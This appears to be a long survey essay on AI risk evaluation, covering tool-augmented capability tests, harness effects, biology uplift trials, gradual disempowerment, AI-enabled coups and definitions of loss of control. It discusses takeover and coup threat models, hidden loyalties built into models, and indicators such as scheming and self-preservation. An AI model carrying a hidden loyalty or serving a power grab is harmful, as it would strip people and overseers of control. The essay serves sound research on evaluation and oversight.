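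Programs that search for software flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this that language models add less to the danger than people think, because they build on tools that society has already learned to live with. But this could also support the opposite conclusion, because many people who could download such a program would not know how to use it. If a model can run the program for them, the program's power adds to the danger from the model. Which effect is larger depends on how many attackers lacked only the skill to operate the tools, which the essay does not estimate.

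### Testing the model with its tools attached

Supporters of capability thresholds reply that evaluators can connect the tools and run the test again. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing models both with and without such additions, and Davidson and colleagues recommended using the best enhancements available. Developers now do some of this. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, includes versions of two biology benchmarks in which the model can use tools. It warns that good tools may mask differences between models, which would make the models harder to rank. This would also matter for preventing misuse, because keeping a strong model from attackers achieves little if a weak model with a good tool does as well.

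Twenty tools can be combined in over a million ways, but evaluators can avoid testing each combination by giving the model all twenty and letting it choose. This works only if the model chooses well, and it covers only tools that the evaluators know about and can get. Criminals may have private software, and a state may have laboratory equipment that evaluators could not obtain.

Users are harder to include in an evaluation than software. An evaluator who wants to know what a model adds for an experienced virologist has to recruit experienced virologists, and has no realistic substitute for a state weapons programme. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers will try hard enough at such testing. If a developer finds that its model gives out dangerous information, it can train the model to stop. If it builds an effective hacking system around the model, it has no comparable fix, and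 would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway. They conclude that outsiders should lead this kind of testing.

### Why the results need a margin or an expiry date

Even a thorough test covers only the tools that exist when it is run. Shevlane and colleagues list this among the limitations of evaluation, noting that a model might later use other models, released after the test, as tools. The set *T* in the formula keeps growing, so an attack that was not feasible in March may be feasible in September with the same model and users.

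Developers already leave a margin below their thresholds, and Davidson and colleagues suggest using such a safety buffer to allow for later tools. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A larger buffer stays sufficient for longer as new tools appear, but it also requires safeguards on more models that would have been harmless without them.

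A buffer of a given size implies an expiry date. Suppose a bare model would need *k* times as much training compute to reach the danger level, and new tools add the equivalent of a factor *g* each year. The buffer runs out after

*t* = log *k* / log *g* years.

With invented values of *k* = 10 and *g* = 3, that is about 2.1 years. If someone releases a tool with a gain of 5 the day after the test, only a factor of 2 is left, which will last less than eight months.

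The calculation assumes that gains from different tools multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gains partly overlap, which would make the buffer last longer. But they note that the measure fails for tools that let a model do something no model could do without them, such as run code or browse the web. No amount of spare compute is a reliable buffer against such a tool, so developers also need to retest when something important changes.

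Existing proposals for when to retest a model mostly overlook changes made by other companies. Shevlane and colleagues would have a developer retest when it updates a model or connects it to new external tools, and Musheno asks for reassessment after material changes in a model's performance. Neither proposal would require a retest if another company released a powerful model that anyone could connect to the old one. A developer could add major outside releases to its list of triggers, but it will not notice all of them, so it should also set a fixed date for retesting.

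A developer's options after a worrying retest depend on how it released the model. If users access the model through the developer's servers, the developer can restrict features or watch for suspicious requests, and Davidson and colleagues think such monitoring could justify a smaller buffer. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them, so the buffer has to be large enough at release to cover every tool people will ever connect to the model.

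## The case that people could lose power without autonomous AI

Evaluators look for attacks in which somebody misuses a model or the model pursues goals of its own. Some researchers think people could lose their power over society without either. Companies, governments and consumers would hand work to AI one decision at a time, for ordinary reasons such as price, until institutions no longer needed people and had little reason to serve them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out this argument in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*, assuming no sudden jump in AI abilities and no coordinated bid for power by AI systems. In their account, AI may do a great deal of work unattended, but only because people found it convenient to hand that work over.

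### Why institutions serve people now

The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting, and by being needed for their labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
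4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

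People exert explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also exert implicit control without intending to. Somebody in a rich country can buy coffee every morning because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer also has a job and can pay. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, while pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. People are the main buyers and the main producers, so the economy makes much of what they want without anyone planning it.

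Explicit control depends on implicit control more than it seems to. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the customers' money matters. An election result takes effect because officials, police officers and soldiers act on it. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and they can refuse orders. If AI does these jobs, citizens can still vote, but governments have one less reason to respect the vote.

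This argument depends on AI replacing people very widely. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. If people keep an advantage in enough jobs that employers and governments still need them, they also keep their implicit control, and the argument is much weaker.

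### From lost wages to weaker accountability

Taxation is the clearest example of how this might happen. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue, of which 80 depend on people's work (the figures are invented). If a protest movement persuades a tenth of the workforce to stay at home, the government loses 8% of its revenue and has a strong reason to negotiate. Companies then replace most of their employees with AI, because competitors that do so can charge less. The government taxes AI profits to make up for the lost income tax, and its revenue rises to 200 units. Only 10 of those units now depend on people's work, so the same strike would cost the government 0.5% of its revenue.

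The government has also lost a financial reason to look after its citizens. Educated, healthy workers used to repay part of the cost of schools and hospitals through their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states paid for education and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where they think such investment helped turn autocracies into democracies within two generations. AI could remove that pressure. Even if elections continued, politicians would risk less by ignoring the public.

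Something similar has already happened in rentier states, which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are well above the world average. An accurate description of Saudi Arabia would support the argument better, because the state pays for generous services but gives citizens little say in how it governs.

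Norway fits the argument less well, because it was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there and has remained one. Supporters of the argument can reply that Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, whereas a state run on AI might not. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that no existing country is a close test of the argument. Oil states are evidence that governments can become less accountable when they depend less on their citizens' taxes, but not of what happens when a government hardly needs its citizens at all.

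The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and share the money. *Position* calls for governments to pass such a tax soon, before they lose the incentive. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue, but warn that redistribution can deepen people's dependence on the state. A citizen who lives on state payments has an income but no leverage, and the state can threaten to stop the payments. People who own shares in AI companies would be less exposed to this threat. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership alone would be enough, citing the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

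### How the economy, culture and the state push one another

If the economy stopped serving people, voters might use the state to protect wages, or the public might shun companies that replaced their staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect these checks to be unreliable, because institutions can just as easily influence each other in harmful ways. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes. An AI company could similarly spend some of the profit from replacing workers on lobbying and advertising, win looser rules and a friendlier public, and then replace more workers. The largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI.

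A state can push back, but each way of doing so relies more heavily on an institution that is itself under pressure. If the government decides what AI systems may say in order to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over how citizens understand the world. If citizens instead get more direct power over the government, whoever shapes public opinion also gains power.

Culture has had a safeguard in that ideas needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and spread ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour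 in models from other companies. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and a chatbot's personality falls far short of an ideology that can survive without human believers.

People could lose power before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent AI agents. Such a team may win because it is faster, even if its work reflects values that people working without AI would not have expressed. The work as a whole could drift away from those people's values even though a person would still approve each piece.

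Every feedback loop in this account makes matters worse, and Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it leaves out the resistance people would put up. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they worry that a company or country that holds back will fall behind one that doesn't, so resistance would have to be coordinated both within and between countries.

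### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Crime might fall and public services might improve while politicians came to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what existing laws say. They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing but who have little influence over the states they live in.

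Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a wealthy economy. Relative disempowerment can become absolute through rising prices. Suppose people's total income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. If people began with all of the income, they now have 2% of it. They are better off as long as prices hold steady. But if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity tenfold, people can afford only a fifth as much of either as before, even if entertainment becomes almost free.

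Neither kind is necessarily permanent. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A right to vote isn't such a means if voting no longer changes anything. The paper rates human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), and notes that a low value describes only the moment of assessment. The scale doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people, so a democracy and a dictatorship could receive the same rating.

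### Many small harms and one trigger

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that might involve no disaster until very late. By contrast, Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes an accumulative hypothesis, under which smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She distinguishes this from the decisive hypothesis, under which an abrupt, large event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example of such an event is a superintelligent system taking over the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal.

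Under the decisive hypothesis, the trouble starts with one system that can reach almost everything, so the damage spreads quickly and nothing counteracts it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems cause local problems that spread through particular sectors and then make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate a response. Regional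 conflicts grow into larger wars.

An indicator of hacking ability might well warn of the blackout in this story before it happened, but it wouldn't measure how well society could withstand one. In a stable country, engineers might restore the power in days while most people waited. In Kasirzadeh's 2040, the same attack could be more than a weakened society could withstand. A developer that sets its threshold by the damage an attack would do today would set it too high for a more fragile world.

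The weakest part of her case is the claim that the collapse would be irreversible. She acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how far a shock can travel, but it also shows that an interconnected world can recover, since most economies were growing again the following year. Her hypothesis depends on the separate claim that earlier harms would have destroyed the ability to recover, and she leaves it to later research to measure how close a society is to that point.

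### A few people with obedient AI

People could also lose power to other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could seize control of a country using AI that follows the group's instructions throughout. Anyone who tried this in the past needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them might refuse, leak the plan or change sides. AI that can do their jobs makes their cooperation unnecessary.

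Davidson and his co-authors worry about three ways of preparing such a coup. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons faster than anyone could respond.

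Kulveit and colleagues reach part of this conclusion by a different argument. They expect governments to want AI officials because such officials, if the government can control them, won't build up their own power or disobey on grounds of conscience. An honest government would like such officials because they reduce corruption, but they would also suit a president who wanted to ignore an election result.

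Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier. An army that has replaced most of its soldiers with machines to save money has fewer people who could refuse to fire on a crowd. The risk of a coup then depends largely on who can give the machines orders and whether rivals have machines of similar quality. If several parts of the state control comparable AI systems, and those systems refuse illegal orders, a coup might be no easier than it is now.

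### Who loses control, and of what

Many researchers would not call any of these outcomes a "loss of control", because they use the phrase for cases in which people fail to constrain an AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this definition is too narrow. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. A goal that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, doesn't count.

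Under this definition, people can lose control without AI gaining any. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts dealing with fabricated evidence, which AI makes easy to produce but which is still hard to check. A court's goal is to establish what happened. If there are more fakes than its staff have time to check, the court loses the ability to do so, even though no AI system has taken it over.

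The definition also requires specifying who is in control and at what level. After a successful coup, its leaders have more control than before and everyone else has less, so it isn't useful to ask whether "humanity" has lost control. Under relative disempowerment, a person might have more control over daily life, with better medicine and more free time, but almost none over the laws. A survey asking people whether they feel in control could miss this change.

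Chin and colleagues' framework is so broad that an indicator counting every failure it covers would give alarms constantly. They apply it to the payments company Klarna, which let an AI assistant take over much of its customer service, cut its staff, and resumed hiring after service quality fell. They also apply it to a tasteless advertising slogan that Starbucks Korea produced with AI, and they say the potential for losing control in this sense has existed for a long time. An indicator for the cases that matter here needs the added condition from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people cannot get their influence back. Klarna does not meet that condition, because it could regain its influence by hiring people.

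### What the usual tests would miss

The choice of definition affects what people measure. Chin and colleagues report a 2026 proposal for seven indicators of loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that generalise wrongly from training, and drift in a model's behaviour. All seven are properties of an AI system. Developers' tests for self-replication (whether a model can copy itself to other computers) also measure a property of the system. People could lose power by any of the three routes without these indicators or tests detecting it.

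| Route | What it bypasses | What AI still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Any attack, plan or AI system that seeks power | Most paid and official work, at a competitive price |
| Accumulative risk | Any single system able to cause the catastrophe by itself | Enough to damage several sectors at once, including jobs, public debate and security |
| Seizure of power by people | Disobedient AI, and the consent of many soldiers and officials | The work of the people who could otherwise refuse |

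The warning indicators are likely, but not certain, to miss these routes. A model with a hidden loyalty has something to conceal, so a good test for deception might expose it. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes manipulation, and a test for that could give an alarm years before the blackout. But a model that openly obeys whoever is in charge would correctly pass a test for scheming, because it isn't scheming. Making models more obedient could reduce the risk of an AI takeover while making them more useful to the leaders of a coup.

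Every route requires some AI capability. A general whose AI cannot operate a drone or run a ministry still needs soldiers and officials, and a company whose AI makes too many mistakes still needs employees. Low scores across a wide range of practical work would therefore be evidence against both gradual disempowerment and a coup. They would be weaker evidence against the accumulative route, since fabricated media and mass surveillance do damage even when AI cannot do most jobs.

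Most capability thresholds also describe a different ability from the one that matters here. Thresholds for weapons and hacking usually concern expert performance in a narrow field. Replacement depends on breadth and price, and it can begin while AI is still well below the level of the best people. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI-generated stories and pictures have already spread widely because they are cheap and easy to personalise, even where the best human work is still better. A threshold for automated AI research comes closer because it concerns replacing people at valuable work, but it covers only one profession.

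Once AI can do the work, the danger can grow without any change in the model. One ministry might use it to draft letters, and five years later fifty ministries might use it to decide who receives benefits, with no staff left who know how to make the decision. The model's test scores would be the same on both dates. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring society as well as the models, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP.

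## Do tools create danger that knowledge tests miss?

If a knowledge test, such as a set of expert virology questions, is a good warning indicator, models that score low on it should still fail at the dangerous job when connected to specialist software. People who judge the whole system, rather than one bottleneck capability, expect experiments to show that some of these models succeed.

The result to look for is a model that doesn't trigger a warning on the knowledge test but does well with tools. A model that knows a great deal but can't operate the software would only cause a false alarm, which wastes resources but doesn't let a danger go unnoticed. Researchers published several relevant studies in 2026, many of them in biology, but each covers only part of the comparison between knowledge and tool use.

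### Fifteen models at a protein design job

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether language models can operate biological AI models, programs that each do one job, such as proposing a new version of a protein. They gave 15 language models a protein design project with potential for misuse, and withheld the sensitive details from their paper. One task asked for a plan of the whole project. Eight more covered the work itself, from finding published data to running the design software and judging its output. Each of these eight tasks supplied the correct results needed from earlier ones, so early mistakes didn't affect later tasks. Every model had ten tries at each task, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

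Seven of the models refused every task. All seven were from Anthropic or OpenAI, and they included both companies' newest models in the study. A refusal is no evidence of what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, so these seven results can't count as negative results for the warning indicator.

Gemini 3 Pro, from Google, was the only model to succeed at least once on each of the eight execution tasks. Multiplying its success rates gives an estimate for the whole project:

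1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

That estimate is rough. Two of the eight rates come from three successes in ten tries, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Multiplying the rates also assumes that the steps are independent. A user who noticed a failed step and repeated it would do better than 2.7%, while one who carried an unnoticed mistake forward would do worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had similar average scores to Gemini 3 Pro, but on one step it never earned a perfect score, so the same calculation gives it zero.

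The average scores on single tasks are more useful here, because some tasks depended much more on tools than others.

| | Planning the project | Identifying key features from the literature | Running the design software | Judging the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
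| Human experts | 0.55 | not tested | 0.86 | 0.70 |

*Average scores from Cai and colleagues, where 1 is perfect. Runs in which a model refused do not count.*

GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, scored highest of any model on the literature task. It used its tools little or not at all on that task, and Cai and colleagues suspect that it was reciting from its training data. It also wrote the most complete plans. But it scored zero at running the design software and close to zero at judging the results, so its strong performance on knowledge did not extend to using tools.

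Ranking the models on the literature task alone would have put GPT-OSS 120B far above Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude Sonnet 4 was better at the hands-on work. For GPT-OSS 120B, the literature score would have been a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4 is nearer to the case that critics of knowledge tests have in mind, since it was middling on the literature and among the best with the software. The evidence is thin, though. Claude Sonnet 4's 0.48 on the literature task isn't low, and one task about one protein is a poor substitute for a knowledge test. GPT-OSS 120B also refused seven of its ten tries at running the software, so its score of zero there rests on only three tries. Its 0.05 for judging the results is better supported, because it refused none of those tries.

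Some of the low scores may have had little to do with ability. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, two other downloadable models, often stopped before they had finished. On the software task, Kimi K2 scored 0.48 overall but 0.96 in the five runs it didn't abandon, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.29 overall but 0.97 in the three it didn't abandon. A few lines of code that prompted the model to continue might have recovered much of the difference. If so, someone who added that code could do far better with these models than the overall scores suggest.

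Cai and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 11 human experts. Those who had used such software averaged 0.94 at running it, compared with 0.72 for those who hadn't. But the experts as a group made less complete plans than the top models. The researchers conclude that people and models have complementary strengths, which is plausible, but they didn't test a person and a model working together.

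ABLE did not test the models without tools, so it cannot show how much the tools added. The researchers installed the design software in advance, so the models skipped a step that can take considerable expertise. They didn't make any of the proteins to see whether the designs worked, and they didn't test models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

### The same models before and after they get tools

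A month later, *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) came closer to the missing comparison. The researchers gave 15 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, 30 hazardous biological design tasks. Each model first proposed designs without tools, then revised them with specialist software in up to four rounds. They scored the designs mainly against measurements from past laboratory experiments, so nobody had to make anything dangerous.

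A risk score of 0 is about the average of all measured variants, and 1 is one standard deviation more hazardous. The models averaged 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with them. The share of designs in the most hazardous tenth rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with 10% for random picks.

Tools therefore raised the average score by about a third, so the models could reach three quarters of the final score without them. This is a modest effect compared with what we would expect if tools turned harmless models into dangerous ones. The gains could still be large in particular cases, because the score is an average over 30 tasks and 15 models.

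Even the modest effect is uncertain, because each model answered first without tools and then with them in the same run. In the second stage it could also reconsider its first answer, which can help even without tools. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of tools from that of revision by letting models revise without tools, but the results were too noisy to use. They also ran the models at a low reasoning setting where the developer offered a choice.

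The study also leaves out the knowledge test. A model can know the facts but fail to apply them to a practical job, and it can do that job better when given tools. DRYLAB-Bench measures only the improvement from tools, since its models were already designing something in the condition without them. A model might do badly on a quiz but design well even without tools, in which case the quiz would miss a danger that tools didn't create.

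Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) built *ABC-Bench* because, they argue, many widely used biology benchmarks contain only short knowledge questions. They gave eight models software tools and three practical laboratory-related tasks, and every model beat the median human expert on all three. The models did best where published sources already explained the method, and worst where they had to come up with one. This is mildly encouraging for knowledge tests, because it suggests that much of the models' success came from knowing the literature. But the study did not test the models without tools.

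In a follow-up, an older OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure. It succeeded in all three attempts, a better rate than the team had seen in computer simulations. Liu and colleagues think this is because a human assistant kept passing error messages back to the model until its code ran. In the simulations, the model could have checked its own work but often didn't do so thoroughly. The assistant needed no expertise to relay the messages.

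Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results on these tasks when releasing models, so both companies already do part of what critics of knowledge tests ask for. Part of the dispute is whether the cheaper question-and-answer tests can replace these tasks.

### One model, two scores

The clearest comparison of a single model under two conditions comes from outside biology. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with one harness (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves) and 99.9% with another.

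The organisation's Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Neither run used outside tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter, so the difference in scores came from how the software handled the model's memory. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

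Those two figures are the best result from each harness, at different reasoning settings. At the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and at "low" they were 17.5% and 98.0%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than its best score in the Standard harness.

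If a developer had set an alarm at 80% on a test like this, the same model would have triggered it with one harness but not the other. If the developer had tested only with the Standard harness, the model could have crossed the threshold later without further training.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also distort a trend. TNW reports that many news stories, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was still large, but about 37 points of the apparent jump came from the change of harness.

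All six reasoning settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness. This resembles the warning in Meta's report on its coding model that good tools may mask differences between models. The range is narrower in the Provider Adapter partly because no score can exceed 100%.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, looked for the cause using a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On four of the games, the model averaged 9 points in the Standard harness and 72 in the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness drops the oldest moves when the history gets too long. When Lencevicius had the model summarise them instead, the average rose to 63, closing 86% of the gap.

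In a separate experiment, he gave a small OpenAI model a shortened memory and asked it about a fact it had seen earlier. The model answered correctly every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time if it couldn't, about what guessing would achieve. The choice of harness therefore matters most in long tasks where a model has to remember something it worked out or saw only once. A knowledge test usually puts everything the model needs into a single question, so the model would probably score about the same in either harness.

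The breakdown for Gemini 3.8 Flash is less certain than the gap itself. Lencevicius chose games where the gap was already known to be large, and he counted one run for each combination of game and harness. On one game, two runs with the same harness scored 58 and 18.

Improving the software around a model, called its harness, doesn't help every model equally. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that one package of changes let models solve more coding problems when the history of their work nearly filled the available memory. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that a harness that did better than another with one model could do worse with a different model. A developer therefore can't test one model in two harnesses and add the difference to every other model's score as a safety margin.

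None of these games or coding problems is dangerous, and success at them may be a poor guide to success at an attack. But the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that changing the software around a model can matter more than the difference between many generations of models on a leaderboard. The surrounding system can also include other models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that testing models one at a time misses misuse that becomes possible when people use several together.

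### Two trials with novices

All the studies discussed so far leave out most of what a human user contributes. Two trials with models from mid-2025 measured that contribution directly, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of computer-based tasks to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

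Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since the percentages differ by a factor of roughly 3.5, while multiplying the odds for 5% by 4.16 gives about 18%. The effect is large either way. Novices with models also beat experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

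However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 0.49 by itself, while novices with access to models averaged 0.25. This counts against the simple formula that a system has every capability its model, tools and users bring. A model's capability is of little use to a person who doesn't ask for it or who rejects a correct answer.

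Access to models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology exercise, where participants scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the advantage of having models, since finding the right source was a large part of the task. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, which may have affected the result too.

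*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial close to the limit eval that Karnofsky proposed for biological weapons. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. They switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

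Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small, but so few people finished that the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that a model makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

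The two sets of results are closer than their headline figures. At the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, accuracy rises from 5% to about 12%, or 2.4 times, which is within the laboratory trial's range. The trials also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues' trial mostly scored answers and code, while the laboratory trial required participants to keep cells alive and handle small volumes of liquid accurately.

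People who want to judge the whole system can cite the gap between the trials as evidence. Models that beat experts at answering questions gave novices little measurable help in the lab, so the models' scores were a poor guide to what a person could do with them. Tools might provide the missing help. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply once somebody adds software that automates laboratory work, or a better interface for beginners.

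Supporters of bottleneck indicators can also cite this gap. They can argue that practical skill was the bottleneck in the laboratory trial, and that mid-2025 models didn't remove it. They would therefore have developers test whether a model can supply that skill, and worry less about high scores on other tests. The long virology exercise fits this reading too, because models added no measurable benefit once people had the crucial source.

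Neither trial shows which of these readings is right, because neither compared the same people and models with and without additional tools. The laboratory result also suggests that knowledge tests would have overstated the danger from novices using these models, which is the less worrying kind of error. The tests could still understate the danger from trained scientists, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and asking useful follow-up questions.

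### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies has shown a model that raised no warning on a recognised knowledge test but became dangerous when given tools. That is weak reassurance, because none of them was designed to find such a model. To look for one, researchers would have to give the same models a knowledge test and a practical task, and run the task both with and without tools.

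Let *m*₀ be the share of models below the alarm threshold on the knowledge test that nevertheless succeed at the practical task without tools, and *m*₁ the share that succeed with them. The danger that tools create and the knowledge test misses is then *m*₁ − *m*₀. With 20 models below the threshold, the results might look like one of these:

| Succeed without tools | Succeed with tools | *m*₁ − *m*₀ | Interpretation |
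|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 | A silent reading is fairly reliable, with or without tools |
| 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.30 | Tools create danger that the knowledge test misses |
| 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.05 | The knowledge test misses danger, mostly for other reasons |

*Invented figures.*

The last row would mean that developers need a better test of the model. The middle row would mean that they need to test it with tools attached, because even an excellent test of the model alone would miss another route to the harm.

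The problems in existing studies suggest how to design a better one. Researchers should give models the same time and number of attempts with and without tools, in separate runs, so that the benefit of revising an answer isn't mistaken for an effect of tools. They would need versions of the models that don't refuse, which for most leading models requires the developer's cooperation. They should restart runs that stop early and try more than one harness. They should also test weak models as well as leading ones, because a weak model with a strong tool is the combination most likely to go unnoticed.

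Including users makes the experiment much larger. Participants would have to work in four groups, with a model, with specialist tools, with both, and with neither. If *p* is the success rate in each group, the extra effect of combining a model with tools is

*p*(both) − *p*(model) − *p*(tools) + *p*(neither).

For the invented blackout group, whose chance of success was 2% with either the model or the program and 30% with both, this comes to 30 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 28 percentage points. An effect of that size would be easy to detect. But if the success rate were close to the roughly 5% that Hong and colleagues observed, researchers would need about 430 people in each group, or more than 1,700 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. They could use fewer people if they recorded how far each participant got, because the laboratory trial found differences in partial progress that it did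 not find in the number of people who finished.

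## Would a slow loss of human influence show up in any indicator?

Researchers can test in a few weeks what tools add to a model, but they can't run a controlled trial on a whole society. If people gradually lost influence as AI replaced them in companies, culture and government, the evidence would have to come from statistics about those institutions. Kulveit and colleagues, who set out this argument, propose several things to track, and the table shows four of the more specific ones.

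| Proposed metric | What it could catch | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted apart from labour and capital | Income moving away from workers | Changes in the price of AI; spending on data centres |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Managers losing control of hiring and investment | A change in what companies call "major" or "mainly" |
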